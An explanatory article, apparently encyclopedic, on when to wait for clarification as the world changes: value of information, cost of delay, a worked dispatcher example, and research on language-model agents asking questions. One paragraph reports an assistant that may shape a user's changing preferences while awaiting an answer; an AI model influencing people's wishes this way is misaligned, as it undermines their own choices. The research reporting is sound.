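# Deciding whether to wait for clarification when the world keeps changing during the delay

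## The choice between acting, asking and waiting

Deciding whether to wait for clarification is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. Somebody has to act and lacks information that a more knowledgeable person could provide, but the situation may change before the reply arrives. The answer may then be out of date or too late to help. A doctor faces this problem when a patient is getting worse while a blood sample is at the laboratory. So does a traveller who has texted a friend about a hotel while other people are booking its rooms.

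In the 1950s and 1960s, decision analysts worked out how much information is worth to someone about to make a choice. Computer scientists took up the problem of delay around 1990, when they began building programs that advised on emergencies or managed people's calendars. Interest has grown again with language-model agents, which carry out tasks through tool calls and messages. One person may now have several agents working at once and cannot answer them all immediately.

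### Expected utility

In decision theory, an act is something the decision-maker can do. A state is a way the world might be that the decision-maker cannot control and that affects how the act turns out. Each act leads to an outcome in each state, and an outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. The decision-maker does not know which state holds, so each state has a probability, which theorists often read as a degree of belief. On that reading, a probability of 0.6 for rain means being 60% confident that it will rain.

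The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × U(act, state)

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. (In this form the rule assumes that the act has no influence on which state holds. Carrying an umbrella does not bring on rain.)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, since the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If getting wet is instead worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking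 dry and free 8, the order of the outcomes is the same. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Delay often changes those gaps, so an hour's wait can change the right choice even if everybody still ranks the outcomes the same way.

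The formula does not include time. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a paper that dates from 1991, added it by treating the same act at a later moment as a separate option with its own utilities. They needed this for Protos, an experimental program that had to decide how many seconds to keep computing before it recommended a treatment for an acutely ill patient. More computing made the probabilities more accurate, but the patient's prospects declined in the meantime. Waiting for a person's reply involves the same tradeoff between better information and the harm of delay.

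### Five ways to proceed

Someone with an open question, and a person who could answer it, can do one of the following:

- act now, on present beliefs;
- ask, and do nothing further until the answer comes;
- ask, and wait up to a cutoff, a time after which the asker stops waiting and acts on its own judgment;
- ask, and go on with the parts of the job that do not depend on the answer;
- ask, and meanwhile take a provisional action, a step that the asker can undo or redirect at a known cost.

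In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe write such plans as strings of letters. A means that a software agent decides by itself, H that it hands the decision to a human and waits, and H(5)A that it hands the decision over, waits five minutes and then decides alone. The notation grew out of Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. It also includes D, which moves back the deadline for deciding. For example, an assistant that cannot find out whether its user will make a meeting might postpone it by fifteen minutes, at some inconvenience to the other attendees. Because D is used together with waiting, it is better seen as an addition to the options above than as an alternative.

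An agent that acts without waiting for clarification can state its assumptions or leave them unstated. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 language models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user who held back some of the relevant facts. Most of the GPT and Claude models stated the assumptions they made where information was missing, while the Qwen and Google models more often made them without saying so. A traveller who relies on public transport might book a room based on a travel plan and only then discover that the plan assumes a car. Had the plan stated the assumption, the traveller could have objected before paying. Stating an assumption can therefore partly replace asking a question, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

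It is often natural in an office to continue with other work while waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. One agent does not know the longest delivery time the manager would accept. It can submit the question and, while the question is pending (sent, and neither answered nor withdrawn), collect supplier prices and work out the full cost of each offer. It can also look for the missing figure in earlier orders and withdraw the question if it finds it. Two coding agents in the same paper have instead stopped work while they wait for one person to answer them both. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

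Hospital medicine has rules for most of these options. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) bases the timing of antimicrobial drugs on how sick the patient is and how likely an infection is. If the patient may be in septic shock, doctors should treat immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they should investigate rapidly and, if the concern persists, start the drugs before a cutoff of three hours from first suspicion. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they should hold off on the drugs and keep monitoring the patient. Treatment can also be provisional: doctors draw blood for culture, ideally before the first dose, start drugs that cover the likely organisms, and narrow or stop them once the results arrive. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence behind these time limits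 as very low, so the exact hours probably depend a good deal on expert judgment.

### What can change during the delay

The delay is the time between asking a question and being able to act on the answer. Four things can happen to the decision in that time.

The stakes may fall during the delay. Someone finds water coming through the ceiling and phones the plumber to ask which of two valves to close. The answer will still be correct in twenty minutes, but by then the floor will be ruined and closing the right valve will save less. The stakes may also fall faster for one action than for another. Horvitz and Rutledge describe a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart, who has either heart failure or too little blood volume. Treating heart failure means removing fluid, treating low blood volume means adding it, and the wrong choice can kill. In their model, the value of treating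 heart failure decays with a constant ten times as large as the one for low blood volume. The figures are based on the judgment of Rutledge, an emergency physician, and illustrate the mechanism more than they guide treatment.

The facts that determine the right action may change during the delay. Suppose a driver asks a friend who is watching the traffic which of two bridges is clear. Half an hour later, getting across quickly is worth just as much, but the jam may have moved to the other bridge, so an answer that was true when the friend gave it could still send the driver into the queue.

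Outside events may remove an option before the answer arrives. The traveller's friend writes back that she would much prefer the hotel by the station. She still wants to stay there, but a stranger has just taken the last room. Horvitz and Rutledge name competition for limited resources as one source of loss from delay, alongside physical decline and failures of coordination between people who decide separately. Losses from competition tend to be abrupt, because the room keeps its full value until someone else takes it.

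Finally, the asker's own continued work may use up options. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report that spends 30 actions on the wrong table before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The user's wish stayed the same and nobody else removed any options, but the agent's commitment grew, meaning the share of its completed work that depended on the missing information and could not be recovered. Continuing to work after asking is therefore safe only to the extent that the asker can tell which parts of the job the answer won't affect.

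A quicker reply helps in all four cases, but the other remedies depend on the case. Checking again just before acting deals with drift but does not help with the ruined floor. A reservation keeps the hotel room available. Pausing prevents commitment from growing, but it creates idle time and does not stop the leak.

### When waiting helps

Waiting can also bring information without anyone having to ask. The walker with the umbrella might stand in the doorway for ten minutes to see whether the clouds pass.

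Hurricane evacuation poses the same problem with much higher stakes. Forecasts of a storm's track improve as it approaches the coast, but clearing a city takes so long that officials must often decide while the track is still uncertain. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates the tradeoff between missed evacuations and false alarms, using a model of storm motion built from historic tracks. It finds that if officials tolerate at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%.

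Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study the benefit of being able to decide later. For decision-makers in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours of notice, every six hours cut from that requirement can lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. Faster buses or better roads would therefore improve the decision as well as speed up the evacuation, because officials could wait for a better forecast. But once the storm is due to arrive in less time than it takes to empty the city, a full evacuation is no longer possible.

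### What a person wants and how the world is

Whether to wait for an answer also depends on what the question is about. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks for a later flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the ticket number and the list of available flights are in the airline's own systems, so asking the customer for them adds a needless delay. Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer service and found that 89.1% depended on facts about the world and 10.9% on the user's wishes. A database holds most of the facts in that setting, and an agent planning a wedding would presumably have more to ask. Still, the results suggest that an agent can settle many questions without waiting for a person.

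Answers about the state of the world can go out of date sooner than answers about what someone prefers. A free seat may be taken within a minute, whereas a liking for aisle seats usually lasts. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people over 24 weeks and repeatedly asked them how important six aims of care were to them. For five of the aims, such as being comfortable or remaining independent, at least 80% of the people with complete ratings gave stable answers. Only 61% (33 of 54) did so for the sixth, extending life, so preferences about important matters can also change. These are broad aims rather than choices between particular treatments, so they may well be more stable than most of the wishes an assistant has to ask about.

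People sometimes form a preference only after the work begins. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on shopping and travel tasks, includes a shopper who wants carbon-fibre plates in running shoes only after the agent mentions a pair that has them. The shopper had never heard of them, so no question at the outset could have revealed this preference. Other shoppers in the benchmark first want something the shop cannot supply, such as a colour that is out of stock, and settle for something else when they find out. In such cases a later answer is better than an early one, because the person has learned something by then.

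A change in what someone values is harder to deal with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes it from discovering what one wanted all along. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Asking her again would reveal her current preference but would not settle whether the assistant should follow it or her earlier instruction. The assistant may also have helped cause the change, for instance by easing her worries about her health. An assistant that keeps interacting with someone while it waits for their answer can influence that answer.

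Questions about what someone wants can't always wait, even if the answer will stay the same for months, because the agent may be building on a wrong guess in the meantime. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information to agents partway through their tasks. On the benchmark where timing mattered most, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through, while an answer about which data to use still gave some help at around the halfway point. They attribute this to the goal shaping nearly every later step, while input data affects only some of them.

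### The dispatcher and the repair crew

A small invented case makes these trade-offs easy to calculate. A dispatcher has one repair crew and two districts, north and south, one of which needs the crew more. Sending the crew to the district that needs it more at the moment of dispatch is worth 100. Sending it to the other is worth 20, since there is some useful work there too. The dispatcher thinks there is a 0.7 probability that north needs the crew more. A manager can tell the dispatcher which district does.

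The payoffs are the same for both districts, so a dispatcher who acts now should send the crew to the likelier one. The expected utility of sending it north is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

Each hour of delay causes a loss of 2, regardless of what the manager says or where the crew ends up. Scerri and colleagues use the term "wait cost" for a loss like this, which comes from leaving the decision unmade until a given time.

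In the simplest version, the district in greater need stays the same throughout. A harder version adds drift: the greater need moves between the districts at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour in each direction, so it stays in one district for ten hours on average. The dispatcher earns the 100 for choosing the district that has the greater need when the crew leaves, even if the other district had it when the question was sent. With or without drift, a plan that begins with a call to the manager has to be worth more than 76.

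## What an answer is worth when it comes at once

This section assumes that the manager answers the dispatcher's question immediately and that the greater need stays in one district. Suppose the manager also always knows which district needs the crew more. The dispatcher will then always send the crew to the right place and earn 100, compared with an expected 76 from acting alone. If the call is free, the answer is worth the difference, 24.

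### Perfect information

The value of information is the rise in expected utility from choosing after an answer instead of before it. An answer that always reveals the true state is perfect information, and its value is

VPI = sum over all states of P(state) × [highest U(act, state)] − [highest EU(act)]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best act for it. This term is an average because nobody knows beforehand which state the answer will reveal. In the second term, the decision-maker must pick one act for all the states.

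The dispatcher can reach the same figure by asking how often the answer would change the plan. The manager has a 0.7 chance of saying "north", where the crew was going anyway, and a 0.3 chance of saying "south", in which case the dispatcher redirects the crew and gains 80. The expected gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. Decision theorists call the gap between what an act achieved and what the best act would have achieved regret, so the value of perfect information equals the expected regret of acting now.

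No report about the two districts, however detailed, can be worth more than 24 to this dispatcher. If a call costs more than that, the dispatcher doesn't need to find out how reliable the manager is.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed this kind of analysis for deciding whether more data in statistical sampling would repay the cost of collecting it. Ronald Howard generalized it in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He imagined a construction company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its rivals' lowest bid will be, and asked how much the company should pay to learn either one.

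In an invented example, the cost of the work is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between zero and $2 million, independently of the cost. The company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning the rival bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low. Learning the exact cost of the work would add only about $10,400. The company is very unsure of both numbers, but adjusting its bid to the cost would raise its profit much less than adjusting it to the rival bid.

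### Imperfect answers

The manager may sometimes be wrong. The value of an imperfect answer is

VOI = sum over all answers of P(answer) × [highest EU(act), given the answer] − [highest EU(act)]

The dispatcher revises the probabilities by Bayes's rule after hearing the answer. Suppose the manager names the right district 90% of the time, whichever it is. The chance of hearing "south" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. After hearing it, the dispatcher should be 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, confident that south needs the crew more, and should send it there. Hearing "north" raises the probability of north to 95%. The dispatcher should therefore follow the answer either way, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The answer is worth 16, the gain in expected utility over acting without it.

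That figure is net of the harm from wrong answers. In 27% of cases the manager correctly redirects the crew. In 7%, north needs the crew but the manager says "south", and the dispatcher does worse than without the call. The average gain is therefore 80 × (0.27 − 0.07) = 16.

If the manager is right only 70% of the time, hearing "south" leaves the dispatcher at exactly 50/50, with nothing to gain from a change of plan. At 60%, north is still the likelier district after the manager has said "south". In both cases the crew goes north whatever the manager says, so the answer is worth nothing. (Below 30% the answers would become useful again, because the dispatcher could do the opposite.)

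David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s how to rank some sources of information without knowing what anyone will use them for. If randomly corrupting one source's answers would imitate another source, the first is worth at least as much to everyone, whatever their options and payoffs. Randomly flipping a quarter of the answers from the manager who is right 90% of the time makes them equivalent to those of the manager who is right 70% of the time. So nobody should prefer the weaker manager, but that manager's answer can still be valuable to someone else. A dispatcher who starts at 50/50, for example, can expect only 60 from acting alone and would gain 16 from the weaker manager's answer.

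Weak answers can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the original dispatcher can call two colleagues, each right 70% of the time, whose mistakes are independent. Either answer alone is worth nothing. But both colleagues will say "south" with probability 0.21, which would make south 70% likely and justify redirecting the crew. Together, the answers are worth 6.72. Someone who values questions one at a time, and stops when no single question is worth asking, would miss this combined value.

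### Why a free answer cannot lower expected utility

In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot make a decision worse in expectation. Let a* be the act with the highest expected utility before the answer.

1. After any answer, the best act available is at least as good as a*, because a* is still one of the options.
2. This remains true on average over all the answers, with each weighted by its probability.
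3. Averaged in this way, the expected utility of a* is the same as it was before the question, because the revised probabilities average out to the original ones.

The dispatcher can always ignore the manager's answer and still choose a*, so choosing after the answer is at least as good as choosing before it. It is strictly better if some possible answer would make another act better than a*.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea to before Good's work. Good cited other statisticians who had partly anticipated it, L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. Skyrms also sets out the proof's assumptions.

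The answer must be free, and getting it must leave the state and the options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When asked whether it is dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to check. Delay can break this assumption even when asking the question is harmless, because by the time the manager replies, the greater need may be elsewhere or the crew may be able to do less good.

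The asker must also expect to use the answer well. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act. This person may be better off not knowing. The answer does not have to be definite. Paul Graves extended the theorem to experiences that only shift someone's probabilities, as "probably south" might. This requires the person to trust the process beforehand. Supposing that they will end up 80% confident in south, they should now consider south 80% likely.

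The last assumption is about the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both it and a visible $1,000. A predictor with a good record has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the player to take it alone. Suppose she also offers a look inside before the player chooses. Evidential decision theorists, who treat a person's own act as evidence about the state, would presumably refuse to look. They would take both boxes whatever they saw, and expecting to do so is evidence that the closed box is empty. This problem does not arise under the rule used for the dispatcher, because the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

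### Uncertainty and stakes

The answer that is right 70% of the time reduces the dispatcher's uncertainty by about 11%, measured in bits, but it is worth nothing. Such a reduction is usually called *information gain*. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to score questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about a user's goal, but the agent should ask only if it also expects the answer to improve its later use of tools. That condition matters because the agent can learn a lot about the user from an answer that doesn't affect what it should do.

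The value of an answer also depends on how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. If sending the crew to the wrong district were worth 98 instead of 20, a perfect answer would be worth only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to a dispatcher who is 70% sure. If the wrong choice were worse by 1,000, a dispatcher who was 99% sure would still gain 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from asking, and so would have more reason to ask than the less confident dispatcher.

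Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people ask questions in this way. In their first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as one in which a customer at a bar asks what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu had either two or four drinks of each kind. Customers were either equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them.

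With the longer menu, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With the shorter menu, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, and unsure people more often listed all the drinks. This makes sense because listing four drinks takes little effort and works for any customer, so there is little to gain by asking.

In their model, the chance of asking depends on the expected regret of the best available reply. A short list that matches the customer's wish has a utility of 1, a short list that misses it has 0, and the full list has 1 minus a penalty for its length. The expected regret is then the smaller of the chance of guessing wrong and the full list's penalty. With the values they fitted to the data, it is 0.32 for an unsure bartender with the long menu, 0.17 for a nearly certain one, and 0.11 with the short menu in both cases. The model predicted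 the rate of questions well and fitted better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the penalty. It was worse at predicting which of the other replies people chose, partly because they tended to pick the option the scenario had mentioned last.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to do various things after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" when there were one, two or three cabinets. Other instructions involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but further uncertainty did not raise them more. More serious mistakes also raised the ratings, but by less.

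The lack of a difference between two cabinets and three may reflect a threshold rather than a failure to weigh the value of an answer. The chance of opening the wrong cabinet rises from a half to two thirds, but someone who already has enough reason to ask at two has no decision to change at three. Tsvilodub and colleagues also interpret the result this way. The weak effect of making mistakes more serious is harder to explain, though participants did not bear the consequences of opening a wrong door themselves.

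### Language models that estimate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the theory into a procedure for language models. The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. It then considers a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no. For each answer, it estimates how likely the user is to give it, updates the probabilities as if the user had done so, and calculates the expected utility of the best act. The value of the question is the average of these utilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the expected utility of acting now. The model subtracts an amount for the user's time and effort, asks the question with the highest net value, and repeats the process. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

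They tested the procedure in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025:

- guessing one of 100 animals from yes-or-no questions, with a reward of 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases in the same way, with a reward of 10;
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, based on five earlier choices;
- buying a product in a simulated online shop from an instruction with details removed.

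The alternatives were to ask no questions, ask a fixed number, let the model decide when to stop, or keep asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold.

A pair of games shows how stakes affect the decision to stop asking questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the model had the right answer, an alpaca, after eight questions. It was only 55% confident, but it stopped because another question was worth no more than the penalty. A rule that required 90% confidence took 17 questions to give the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so the 90% rule would have stopped there. But with 10 points at stake, the model estimated the value of another question at 0.70, and it continued until it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation.

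The two guessing games share one average score, which counts ten animal games for each diagnosis and has a maximum of 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the procedure scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. However, asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every disease scored 14.40, because a question is nearly always worth asking when the penalty is that small. At 0.05 per question, the procedure scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions, ten, scored 8.30. In the flight task, the procedure needed an average of about one and a half questions to earn the same reward as always asking four. It brought no clear benefit in the shop task, where at 0.05 per question it scored 0.52 and asking nothing scored 0.54.

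Dong and colleagues also varied the charge in the guessing games with Gemini. The procedure's lead over the best alternative grew from 0.34 at a charge of 0.01 to 1.36 at 0.05. At 0.10 the procedure fell behind, scoring 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96 while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that values its questions correctly should not expect to do worse than one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated what some of its questions were worth.

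### Questions about missing details

Many questions an assistant has to ask are about a detail missing from a request, such as the date of a meeting. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses the definitions of the agent's tools to find which details need a question. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of the two Alexes in the contact list has a work number, the agent can call that one. But if the user wants to text Maya, who has both a home and a work number, the agent should ask which one to use.

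Suri and colleagues value a question by how much its answer is expected to raise the probability of the agent's best guess at the complete tool call. Suppose an agent booking a flight doesn't know only two things: which of three cabin classes the traveller wants and whether they have a suitcase. It treats the six possible bookings as equally likely, so its best guess has a probability of 1/6. Asking about the cabin leaves two possibilities and raises the probability to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Asking about the suitcase leaves three and raises it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent should ask about the cabin first.

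This measure counts every incorrect tool call as equally bad. Booking the wrong cabin and permanently deleting a file lower the score by the same amount, although a user would be much more willing to answer a question about the deletion. Of the two procedures, only Dong and colleagues' gives the agent a reason to ask more when a mistake would do more harm.

Suri and colleagues tested their agent with simulated users on tasks such as editing documents, trading stocks and controlling a vehicle. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, it made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative, which put the tool definitions in the model's prompt, reached 55.7% with 2.56 questions, and a basic agent with a tool for asking reached 42.9% with 2.68. The agent's main improvement over the best alternative was therefore that it asked fewer questions, with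 a modest gain in accuracy.

### Badly calibrated probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and a language model's estimates may be badly calibrated, meaning that events it considers 80% likely happen noticeably more or less than 80% of the time. Such errors can lead to the wrong decision about whether to ask. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% probability of north, but the dispatcher is 90% sure. A perfect answer then seems to be worth 8 instead of 24. If making the call loses 10, the dispatcher will not call and will miss a net gain of 14. A dispatcher who underrates the evidence and stays at 50% would value the answer at 40, and might give up 30 to get it, though it is worth only 24.

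But if the call costs 5, both of them will make it, as they should. A poor estimate does harm only when the cost of asking lies between the estimated value and the true one. This may explain why Dong and colleagues' procedure worked even where its probabilities were less reliable. They found that both models were reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diseases, yet Gemini diagnosed up to 55% of cases correctly with the procedure and at most 37% with any alternative. Confidence thresholds don't avoid the problem, since they also depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence.

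These results are a good answer to the objection when the charge for a question is small compared with what is at stake. They are less reassuring when the two are close, as Gemini's losses at the higher charges show. Dong and colleagues could check calibration only for the model's top guess, but a question's value also depends on the probabilities of the other possibilities.

Suri and colleagues give equal probability to every value a missing detail could take, to avoid relying on the model's confidence. But equal probabilities can be badly calibrated too. If nine travellers in ten want economy class, an agent that treats three cabin classes as equally likely will greatly overestimate the value of asking which one a traveller wants.

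### What goes into the cost of a question

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, to represent the effort of reading and answering it. The penalty does not depend on whether the user is waiting for the question or has to interrupt other work. They note that a more realistic penalty could replace it.

Suri and colleagues penalize their agent only for asking about the same detail again. In a test on part of the benchmark, this penalty cut the number of questions by 18 to 27% with little effect on accuracy. But the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. Those questions gained almost nothing, and a small penalty for the first question about each detail might have prevented many of them.

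Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, give each question a penalty equal to the benefit of getting one more of the user's preferences right. With that penalty, asking about one preference is worthwhile only if the answer also helps with others, because even a blind guess between two options is right half the time. For example, someone planning a holiday might ask whether the traveller would rather see a museum or a café, and use the answer to guess which other places to include.

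Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that asking can also make a person look incompetent to a superior and that it delays action, but they did not vary either effect in their experiments. None of the other calculations includes the time until the reply. The simulated users answer before anything else happens, and the animal, the disease and the user's wishes stay the same throughout.

The manager may reply in ten minutes or tomorrow morning, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to keep waiting without knowing which. If the greater need moves to the other district in the meantime, the answer also becomes less valuable, by an amount that depends on how long it took to arrive. If the delay were known and the state stayed fixed, it would be easy to add a penalty for waiting to the penalty for each question.

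## What delay costs when the stakes change with time

Suppose the manager's perfect answer will certainly arrive after d hours. The greater need stays in one district, and each hour of delay still loses 2. A dispatcher who waits earns 100 − 2d, compared with an expected 76 from acting now, so waiting is better for any delay shorter than 12 hours.

That limit applies only to the remaining delay. Suppose the manager promises an answer in ten hours and then, at the tenth hour, asks for five more. Acting at that point is worth 76 − 20 = 56, and waiting is worth 100 − 30 = 70. The dispatcher should keep waiting, even though a 15-hour delay would have been too long at the start, because the first 20 is lost either way.

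Every outcome in this example loses value at the same rate. Often, though, delay harms some outcomes more than others, and it can then change which act is best as well as whether to wait.

### A threshold that moves

Horvitz and Rutledge write u(A, H, t) for the utility of taking action A at time t when hypothesis H is true. Two actions and two hypotheses give four outcomes, each of which can lose value at its own rate. For the dispatcher, let H1 be that north needs the crew more and H2 that south does. A1 is sending the crew north, A2 is sending it south, and p is the probability of H1. Then

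EU(A1, t) = p × u(A1, H1, t) + (1 − p) × u(A1, H2, t)

EU(A2, t) = p × u(A2, H1, t) + (1 − p) × u(A2, H2, t)

Setting these equal and solving for p gives the threshold p*, above which A1 is the better action:

p*(t) = C(t) / [B(t) + C(t)]

When north needs the crew more, the gain from choosing correctly is B(t) = u(A1, H1, t) − u(A2, H1, t). When south needs it more, the gain is C(t) = u(A2, H2, t) − u(A1, H2, t).

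At the start both gains are 80, so the threshold is 0.5 and a dispatcher who is 70% sure of north sends the crew there. Suppose the value of a correct trip north falls by 10 for each hour of delay, perhaps because water is filling a basement, while the other three outcomes keep their value. After five hours B has fallen to 30 and the threshold has risen to 80 / 110, or about 0.73. With no new information, the dispatcher is still 70% sure of north but should now send the crew south.

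If the correct trip south loses value, C shrinks and the threshold falls. If all four outcomes lose 2 an hour, the threshold stays at 0.5, because B and C are differences between outcomes and the loss cancels out. A uniform loss can therefore make waiting a mistake, but it never changes which district to choose.

Horvitz and Rutledge used an imaginary bet to measure the harm of delay for their medical program, Protos. The physician imagines a treatment that would cure the emergency instantly but might instead kill the patient, painlessly and at once, then gives the highest risk of death at which they would still choose it over the ordinary treatment at time t. The acceptable risk rises the longer the ordinary treatment is delayed, and the increase measures the harm done by the delay. Horvitz and Rutledge expressed it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, and fitted straight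 lines or exponential curves to the answers.

For the patient with either heart failure or low blood volume, Protos first used a decay rate of 0.001 per second for the value of correctly treating heart failure. It recommended that treatment after computing for 115 seconds, by which time the value had fallen by 11%. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure, the program raised the rate to 0.008 per second and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. The treatment had already lost 21% of its value, and would have lost 60% by 115 seconds. Protos stopped in the milder case once further computing could not change its recommendation, but it stopped earlier in the severe case because the expected benefit of more computing no longer exceeded the loss from delay.

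However, faster decay did not always shorten the computing time. Sometimes the threshold moved along with the program's estimate of the probability, so it took longer to tell which side of the threshold the estimate was on. Protos also calculated the value of only one further step at a time, and in some cases it kept rating the next step worthwhile while its expected utility fell. Someone who keeps giving a colleague "just five more minutes" to reply may make the same mistake.

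### The expected cost of delayed action

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, a paper that dates from 1997, summarize the harm of delay in one quantity, the expected cost of delayed action:

ECDA(t) = [highest EU(act, now)] − [highest EU(act, t)]

Both terms use present beliefs, so this is what delay costs someone who learns nothing in the meantime. An answer that arrives at time t adds its value of information, calculated with the utilities that hold at that time. Waiting for it is therefore better than acting now if

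VOI(t) > ECDA(t)

With a loss of 2 an hour, the dispatcher's limit is still 12 hours, because 2t reaches 24 at that point. If only the correct trip north loses value, at 10 an hour, the ECDA initially grows by 7 an hour, because north is 70% likely to need the crew. The limit is then 24 divided by 7, or about 3.4 hours.

The formula assumes that whoever acts at time t will choose the best act. Horvitz and Seiver also define a version without this assumption, which replaces the second term with an average over the acts that person might take. Suppose the dispatcher's shift ends during a three-hour delay and a replacement picks a district by tossing a coin. The expected utility is then 60 − 6 = 54, so the cost of delay is 22 instead of 6. Under these formulas, the ECDA is a lower bound on the cost of delay, because a poor later choice can only add to the cost, although Horvitz and Seiver describe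 it as an upper bound.

### Urgency, deadlines and uncertain deadlines

Horvitz and Seiver use the word urgency for a loss that keeps growing with delay, like the dispatcher's 2 an hour. The loss need not grow at a constant rate. Suppose a burst pipe does 30 worth of damage in the first hour and 1 in each hour after that. The dispatcher should not wait even one hour for an answer worth 24. But a dispatcher who hears of the leak an hour late can wait up to 24 hours for the same answer, because each further hour adds only 1. The decision to wait can therefore depend on when the trouble began. If nobody knows, Horvitz and Seiver average the loss from further delay over the possible starting times.

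With a deadline, delay does little or no harm up to a certain moment and a great deal after it. If the crew goes home in six hours and waiting does no other harm, an answer is worth the full 24 if it comes in five hours but nothing if it comes in seven. The dispatcher gains nothing by acting early, so even if the manager has promised an answer only for the seventh hour, the crew can stand by until shortly before they leave in case it comes sooner.

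Often the deadline is uncertain. Suppose there is no hourly loss, but another emergency may take the crew away, at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, and leave the dispatcher with nothing. The chance that the crew is still available after d hours is e^(−0.05d), so waiting is worth 100 × e^(−0.05d). This exceeds 76 for delays of up to ln(100/76) / 0.05, or about 5.5 hours. With the loss of 2 an hour included again, the limit falls to a little over three and a half hours.

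The average time to a deadline is a poor guide to how long one can wait. The emergency is on average 20 hours away, but the dispatcher can wait only 5.5 hours, because by then there is a 24% chance that the crew has gone. That is the most this dispatcher should accept, since waiting is worth 100 times the chance that the crew is still there. The same 24% limit applies to any uncertain deadline with these payoffs. If the emergency were certain to come between 15 and 25 hours from now, and equally likely at any moment in that range, the average would still be 20 hours, but the dispatcher could wait 17.4 hours.

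### Accident victims and shuttle engines

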